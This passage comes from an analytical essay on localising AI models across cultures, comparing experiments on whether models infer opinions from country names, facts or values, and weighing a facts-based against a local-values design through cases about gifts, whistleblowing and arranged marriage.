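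The descriptions also worked better when their wording discouraged the model from inferring too much, for instance from assuming that someone who opposed homosexuality was conservative about everything. A short description of someone's values can evidently evoke a stereotype, just as a country's name can.

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, added norms instead. They gave a model a few survey questions on a topic with each country's most common answers, had it summarise them as norms, and put the summaries into later prompts about the same topic. This raised three models' scores by 0.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale of agreement with 18 countries. However, the prompts still named the country, and the norms restated survey results. One American norm was that belief in heaven is widespread. The gains therefore don't show what a country's name or its living conditions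 would do alone.

CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, comes closest of these experiments to giving a model information without a country's name. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) supplied the country, a relevant value and the local norm separately. In one situation, a guest hands over a wrapped present at a birthday party in Indonesia, where the norm is not to open it immediately. Three models gave advice, and two others judged whether it fitted the documented norm.

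| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country's name | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| True norm, without the name | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country's name and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country's name and a false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Models gave better advice when they were told the norm without the country's name than when they were told the name without the norm, so a model can use a stated convention even if it doesn't know where the convention applies. A third of the situations came with a value description, such as the importance of not offending others. In those situations, two models did about as well with the value alone as with the country's name, and Gemma did worse with the value.

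But the norm nearly gives the answer. Someone told that people don't open gifts immediately already knows what the host should do, while someone told that a country is poor still has to work out whether its people would put the economy before democracy. The experiment shows that models follow conventions when told about them, but not whether they can infer opinions from living conditions.

Models readily follow such information even when it is false. When the prompt said that Indonesians open gifts at once, the models usually gave advice that matched, even when they had answered correctly from the country's name alone. Arif and colleagues then blocked the false norm's influence inside two of the models, and the share of correct advice returned to about what it had been with only the name. The models still had the right information, but the false statement had overridden it.

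### Why a name can't decide the question

Suppose a model predicts that 80% of Russians would choose a strong economy over a good democracy, which is close to the real figure. It may have seen the survey result in its training data, drawn on what it learned about Russian incomes and the collapse of the 1990s, or associated Russians with a preference for order over freedom. Any of these would produce the same 80%. Wang notes that agreement with real averages can't distinguish knowledge of a population from stereotypes about it. It also can't show whether the model relied on the population's values or its conditions.

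By changing the facts in the prompt, a researcher could begin to tell whether a model bases its prediction about Russians on their country's conditions, a memorised survey result, or the idea that they care little about democracy for its own sake. If the prompt says that Russia has been as rich and well governed as Norway for fifty years, a prediction based on conditions should fall a long way. The other two should hardly change.

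### Varying the name, the facts and the values separately

A fuller experiment would give the model every combination of three kinds of information. The prompt could name Russia, the United States or no country. It could describe a poor country whose last elected government presided over a collapse, describe a rich and stable one, or give no facts. It could state that people there would put security before a say in government even if they were rich and safe, state the reverse, or leave out values. For each of the 27 prompts, the model would predict how many people there would choose the strong economy.

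The figures below are invented and cover only some of the prompts. Each column represents a possible model, and all three give the same answer when the prompt contains only the word "Russia".

| Prompt | Relies on conditions | Relies on values | Relies on the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Russia | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unnamed country, poor and unstable | 78% | 54% | 53% |
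| Unnamed country, security first | 55% | 78% | 54% |
| Russia, but rich and stable | 46% | 77% | 79% |
| Russia, but a say in government first | 75% | 45% | 78% |

In the first column, facts about an unnamed country reproduce nearly all of the effect of Russia's name, and changing Russia's conditions removes it, so the gap in the model's answers reflects circumstances. In the second, a description of values does the same, so the gap reflects values. In the third, neither kind of information replaces the name or changes its effect. The model may have memorised the survey answer or learned a fixed stereotype, or the researchers may have left out a fact that matters, such as what people expect from the next election. Adding beliefs as a fourth kind of information would help to check for such an omission.

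Real results would probably be mixed and differ between questions. The effects of a country's name and its facts might also not be additive. In CultureLens, models were much more likely to follow a norm that went against their defaults when the prompt also named a country. Facts about poverty might likewise have more effect when the model already associates the named country with poverty, which is a reason to test combinations instead of adding one piece of information at a time.

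The descriptions of unnamed countries should use invented facts because a model could identify a country from real ones. For example, a population of 144 million and a currency collapse in 1998 point to Russia. Researchers could ask the model to guess the country after each prompt and discard the descriptions it recognises. Inventing facts also lets them combine conditions that seldom occur together, such as wealth and danger. Real rich countries are mostly safe and well governed, so they can't easily show whether wealth, safety or governance affects the model's answers.

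The descriptions would have to avoid giving away the answer. "People here care more about prices than elections" is close to a survey result, and a model could repeat it without reasoning about conditions or values. Some prompts should include irrelevant facts, such as the length of the coastline, to check that the predictions don't change simply because text was added. Researchers should also write new questions, whose results no model can have memorised, and label the answer scales in words.

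Even a clear result would show only how the model predicts people's answers. The model might predict the Russian figure from poverty alone, even if Russians answer as they do for other reasons. Researchers would also need to show the descriptions of unnamed countries to people in Russia and the United States and ask what matters more in each place. If about 75% of both groups chose the economy for the poor country and about 45% for the rich one, their original disagreement probably came from their different circumstances. If Russians chose the economy 20 points more often than Americans for both the poor and the rich country, circumstances alone couldn't explain the gap. It could come from different values, or from different beliefs about things the descriptions didn't settle, such as whether elected governments keep their promises.

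## Should an AI system be adapted to a country by supplying facts or by changing its values?

Supplying facts about local laws, conditions and conventions is usually a better way to adapt an AI system to a country than changing its values. People can check facts, and a model can apply them to the asker's situation. But somebody still has to choose the values the model applies to those facts. People who agree on all the facts might still want different advice on some questions, such as whether a daughter should obey her father about marriage.

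A developer could localise a model in two ways. In the facts design, the developer gives the model local facts but keeps its values the same everywhere, much as parametric universalism applies the same principles under different conditions. In the local-values design, the developer trains or instructs the model to share local values, for example by rewarding answers that match a country's averages in the World Values Survey.

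### A gift, a corrupt official and a marriage

Suppose a man asks how to refuse an expensive watch from his host without giving offence. In his country, people turn down a gift two or three times before accepting it, so the host will take a first "no" as good manners and insist. A model given this convention in its instructions might suggest offering a reason the host can't argue with, such as a rule at work. A model trained on local values would probably suggest much the same, because the goal in both cases is to spare the host's feelings and the convention determines how to do that.

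Next, a nurse discovers that the director of her hospital is selling medicines meant for patients, in a country where officials punish informers. She asks whether to report him. A model could score reporting him as

score = (chance that a report stops him × value of stopping him) − (chance of retaliation × harm of retaliation),

and recommend a report if the score is above zero. In this invented example, both designs put the harm of retaliation at 600. The facts design puts the value of stopping the director at 100, and the local-values design puts it at 10.

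| Situation | Chance that a report stops him | Chance of retaliation | Score, facts design | Score, local-values design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials punish informers | 10% | 30% | −170 | −179 |
| A new law protects informers | 50% | 1% | 44 | −1 |

Both designs advise her to keep quiet at first, but only the facts design changes its advice after the new law. The developer may have got the 10 from a survey in which few people said they would report an official. If the low number reflects fear, the developer has mistaken people's circumstances for their values, and the model will keep discouraging reports after the danger has passed. The Sri Lankan survey that found only 8% support for opposing corruption could easily be misread in this way. But if people really do care that little about corruption, the local-values design represents them correctly.

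In the third request, a 23-year-old woman asks whether she should obey her father, who wants her to marry a man she hardly knows. If the single set of values in the facts design gives great weight to people's own choices, the model would tell her that the decision is hers, but local facts could still change its advice a good deal. If she would lose her home by refusing, it might suggest asking for a year's delay, or getting an aunt to speak to her father first. In a country where most people think children should obey their parents, a model trained on local values might tell her to accept unless there is something wrong with the man.

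The two designs would still produce different advice if she had a good job and a flat in another city, and her father was sure to forgive her within a month. A system given these facts would have little reason to advise caution, while one given local values would still tell her to obey.

### Why facts are easier to correct

The nurse can look up whether the law protects her. If the model has an old version of the law, she can point this out, and the developer can correct one line of text. But she can't see how much weight the model learned to give loyalty during training, and even if she could, nobody could tell her what the right weight would be.

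A model can also use facts about a nurse's own situation. In the capital, she might have a 40% chance of stopping the director and a 5% chance of facing retaliation. Under the facts design's values, reporting him scores 40 − 30 = 10, so she should report him. In a province where the director's cousin runs the police, she should keep quiet under the same values. Advice based on a national average would be wrong for one of these two nurses, so the model should ask where she works.

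Survey averages are also a doubtful guide to what people want in a particular situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 150 people from each of four cultures: China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard values questionnaires. They also chose situations they considered realistic and important in their own culture, and said which values should come first in each. The questionnaires only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. Estimates of a culture's values also shifted when the researchers included only some of its subgroups.

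The study may make questionnaires look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately kept situations in which several priorities were defensible. But those are the situations in which developers most need guidance. Yao and colleagues also found that people could give similar answers for different reasons. Two parents might both tell the daughter to wait a year, one to give her time to find work and the other to give her time to change her mind. A model trained only on the answer "wait" wouldn't learn which reason to apply to the next question.

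Supplied facts can be wrong too, and models tend to accept what developers tell them. In the CultureLens experiment, models usually followed a false norm even when they had given the right advice without it. A government supplying the facts might claim that informers are perfectly safe. The advantage of supplying facts therefore depends on whether outsiders can see and dispute them.

### Whose values, and which facts?

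A developer who adapts an AI system by supplying facts about each country must still choose the one set of values it applies everywhere. Models' default answers lean towards self-expression, so keeping the defaults would apply that leaning in every country. Even with all the facts about Jordanian law and family life, a model could give a Jordanian daughter the advice that a Dutch friend would give her.

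Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, call it value imposition when developers build their own region's values into a system that people use all over the world. Developers often do this without noticing, and the people who use the system have little chance to object. Supplying local facts doesn't solve this problem and may hide it, because advice that mentions the right laws and customs sounds local.

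Choosing which facts to supply also involves values. For the question about marriage, one developer might list the woman's legal right to refuse, the rate of violence in forced marriages and shelter addresses. Another might list how much childcare help couples get from families that approved of the match, and how often women who break with their parents regret it. Both lists could be entirely true and still lead to different advice. Publishing the list would help, as would having people who disagree about marriage write it together, but somebody would still have to decide what to leave out.

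### When local beliefs are false

Suppose the man is the daughter's first cousin. A large study of births in Bradford, England, found that marriages between cousins roughly double the risk of a birth defect, from about 3% to 6%, but most people in her region believe that such marriages carry no risk for the children. The developer should give the model the local view as a common belief, not as a fact. The model can then give the daughter the correct figures and warn her that her father may not believe them.

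The local-values design handles this case less well, because a model trained to match local approval of cousin marriage would copy an attitude that depends partly on the false belief, and might not change its advice when given the correct figures.

A model doesn't have to correct every belief it considers false. *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its model, gives the example of a user who asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that Claude is only describing the practice, and the user can ask what Claude thinks of it. Anthropic wants more care where a practice could do harm, as with alternative medicine. Cousin marriage seems to call for the same care, since the children bear the risk. Religious beliefs are harder to handle because evidence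 can't settle whether they are true.

### When local conditions are unjust

The nurse's danger is a fact, but it exists because officials choose to punish informers. A model that advises every nurse to keep quiet helps keep such officials in power. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic suggests an approach to harmful requests that is also relevant here. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Claude should imagine 1,000 users sending the same one and choose the best response to all of them.

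If 1,000 nurses ask about corrupt directors, the best policy may differ from the best advice to a nurse who acts alone. Officials can easily dismiss one nurse, but would find it harder to dismiss 50 who complain together. A good answer might therefore mention a union, a journalist or a foreign donor's hotline, as well as the risk. It shouldn't push a nurse to take that risk for the good of the country, since she is the one who would lose her job. The facts design can include all this, but only if the developer supplies facts about how people might change a condition as well as facts about the condition itself.

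Unjust conditions can also affect what people want. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with hardship for a long time often come to want only what seems possible, so their reports can hide how badly off they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India were generally worse off. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. Men there got better pay and promotions, but she didn't complain because she took this for granted.

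Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people have lowered to fit their circumstances. These preferences are a serious problem for training a model on a country's values, because national averages include the answers of people who have given up hoping for anything better. If many women say that daughters should obey, and say so because they have never known one who could safely refuse, their own daughters will get the same advice from a model trained on those answers.

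The facts design has the same problem if the model only helps the user get what she says she wants. Sen and Nussbaum would look at what she is able to do, such as earn a living, leave the house or refuse a husband, as well as how satisfied she is. A model could follow their approach by telling her about options she may not know of and then asking what she wants.

Outsiders can easily misuse the idea, though, by dismissing any preference that looks strange from abroad as an adaptation to injustice. The philosopher Serene Khader has argued that women who go along with unfair customs are often making a sensible bargain, giving up one thing to protect another. The daughter might know the choice is unfair and accept the marriage because it will pay for her sister's education.

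If she would still want to obey even with money, somewhere to live and no fear of her relatives, obedience may be one of her fundamental values. A model that overruled her on the grounds that she acquired this value by growing up without alternatives would be making the decision for her, as her father is trying to do.

### What speaks for local values

If people in two countries would still disagree if they knew all the same facts, one set of values can't suit both. Suppose most people in a country think that adult children owe their parents a say in whom they marry. A model that mentions the parents' wishes only as a risk to manage will seem to many of them to overlook that duty, however accurate its facts.

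Yao and colleagues also argue that cultural communities are a useful middle level between one universal standard and personal tailoring, because learning each user's values separately takes a lot of resources and individual preferences don't settle what is appropriate between people who have expectations of each other. This works well for wedding etiquette, but less well when members of a community disagree about who owes what to whom.

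A single set of values could also make people's opinions more alike. In the constitution, Anthropic points out that Claude talks with many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could have a much larger effect than one person doing the same. The local-values design would spread this influence over many viewpoints but could increase conformity within each country. The daughter already hears the majority's opinion from her relatives, and a chatbot with local values would add to the pressure to agree.

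Local values may also conflict with human rights. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) put questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. They measured how closely the answers matched those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, and whether they conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or with three regional charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Models whose answers were less like those of WEIRD countries, such as BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers, but these were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, especially on gender and equality. For example, some models agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is.

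This difference is small, and the study compared existing models instead of localising one. BLOOM dates from 2022 and had far less training than GPT-4 to avoid offensive statements, which could explain its answers as well as a cultural difference could. The statement about husbands could also partly reflect circumstances, since people in a dangerous city may want to know where their relatives are. A researcher could check by asking whether a wife should always know where her husband is. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a model less like Western populations is fairer to everyone else.

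Anyone who chooses the local-values design also has to say whose values count. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Many did not clearly define the population whose judgments mattered, and few gave a theoretical reason for their choices.

### Human rights as a common minimum

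Prabhakaran and colleagues propose that developers everywhere start from human rights. They point out that the committee that drafted the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights included members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India as well as the Western powers. They also cite evidence of some support for these rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. Movements in many places have since claimed these rights, including indigenous movements and the Arab Spring.

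Some critics consider human rights a Western idea, or even a tool of empire. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western governments have used human rights selectively. They reply that people have also used them against authoritarian governments and colonial rulers, and that activists from poorer countries helped build the institutions that protect them. Another objection is that rights leave out important things, such as collective goods and a fair distribution of wealth. The researchers largely agree, and regard respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. They suggest building on it to suit particular places.

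Such a minimum would leave much of the three requests unresolved. It doesn't apply to the watch. It protects the nurse's freedom to speak, but doesn't settle whether she should risk her job. For the daughter, the Declaration requires the free and full consent of both spouses, so a model should refuse to help her father force her to marry. But she may also freely consent because she wants to please him, and the Declaration gives no guidance on whether she should.

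The right to choose a spouse was disputed from the start. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, whose delegate had objected to its provisions on marriage. Support for human rights in general may therefore be weaker evidence of agreement on this right, the one that matters most to the daughter.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel, one of the researchers behind the human-rights proposal, argues more generally that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. On his view, developers don't need to find out which moral theory is true, but they can't simply copy what people already do or believe, because people could be mistaken. This counts equally against training a model on survey averages and against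 treating a model's default answers as correct.

A father who believes in obedience and a daughter who doesn't might both accept that a chatbot should tell users the truth about the law, refuse to help anyone make threats, and leave family decisions to the family. The father could accept this because he doesn't want a foreign company lecturing his daughter, and she could accept it because she wants to decide for herself. But they might disagree about whether "the family" means him or her. If he believes a daughter has no right to refuse, he would probably reject any principle that protects her choice. Gabriel's approach can avoid much imposition, but some people will still live with rules they reject.

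### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI mostly describes adapting AI to a country by supplying facts. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company says that useful AI has to speak local languages, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". Its one named example is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI allows localisation to change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. It also rules out certain uses in every country, including persecution, mass surveillance and undermining human autonomy.

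Local law can still limit what users learn. If a law forces OpenAI to omit information, ChatGPT is supposed to say what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. In a country that banned information about shelters, a woman would learn that ChatGPT had left it out, but she would have to find it elsewhere.

OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values for all the company's models: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attention to people's circumstances and to relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its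 Model Spec* that the ban on certain uses did not change.

The new Spec lets a model adapt its style to a user's language, culture and personal preferences, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model shouldn't use these to guess which point of view the user wants to hear. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a court decision. The model should still describe both sides. The same would presumably apply to a user who mentions being from Jordan.

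OpenAI also wants models to consider how users might respond to information they lack, but not to treat a prediction of what users would eventually decide as their actual decision. This is close to telling the daughter about her options and leaving the choice to her. But thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in hard cases. OpenAI also admits that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

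Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Its constitution defines "good values" as care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of correct values. It lists considerations for Claude to weigh, in no particular order, including people's autonomy, legitimate authority, individual wellbeing and equal treatment. Anthropic also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to make biological weapons, and lets businesses and users adjust many default behaviours.

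The constitution therefore resembles the facts design: Claude has the same broad concerns everywhere, and local circumstances affect what it does about them. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a passage expressing the hope that people from many ethical traditions would find Claude sensible and "culturally savvy". But people from those traditions could accept the whole list of concerns and still disagree about how much a father's wishes should count. If Claude's training left it with a Western sense of the right balance, the list wouldn't correct that.

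Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes how the company sought advice from scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it isn't aligning Claude with any one tradition and wants it to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour. Such discussions can reveal objections the company hadn't thought of, but clergy and scholars may not speak for the daughters in their communities.

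### What users say they want

Much less is known about what ordinary users in different countries want. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company changed some rules in response to disagreements. A survey of this size provides little evidence about any one country. If the sample had 50 people from each of 20 countries, a result of 50% for one country would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

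People in different countries may also want different relationships with AI. Xiao Ge and colleagues reported in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) that Chinese participants cared less about controlling AI, and more about feeling connected to it, than European Americans did. Someone who wants connection may prefer a chatbot that takes sides like a relative, while someone who wants control may prefer one that lists the options. But Ge and colleagues didn't ask participants to choose between supplying facts and changing values.

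OpenAI says governments consistently tell it they want AI systems they can help build, not just translated ones. But a government that punishes whistleblowers probably wants different things from a chatbot than a nurse who is thinking of reporting wrongdoing.

A better survey would show people in each country two unlabeled answers to the same request, one from each design. For the question about marriage, researchers should survey fathers and daughters separately and ask which answer they would want if they were writing to the chatbot themselves. A father who wants his daughter to hear about obedience may not want a chatbot to lecture him about obeying his own father.
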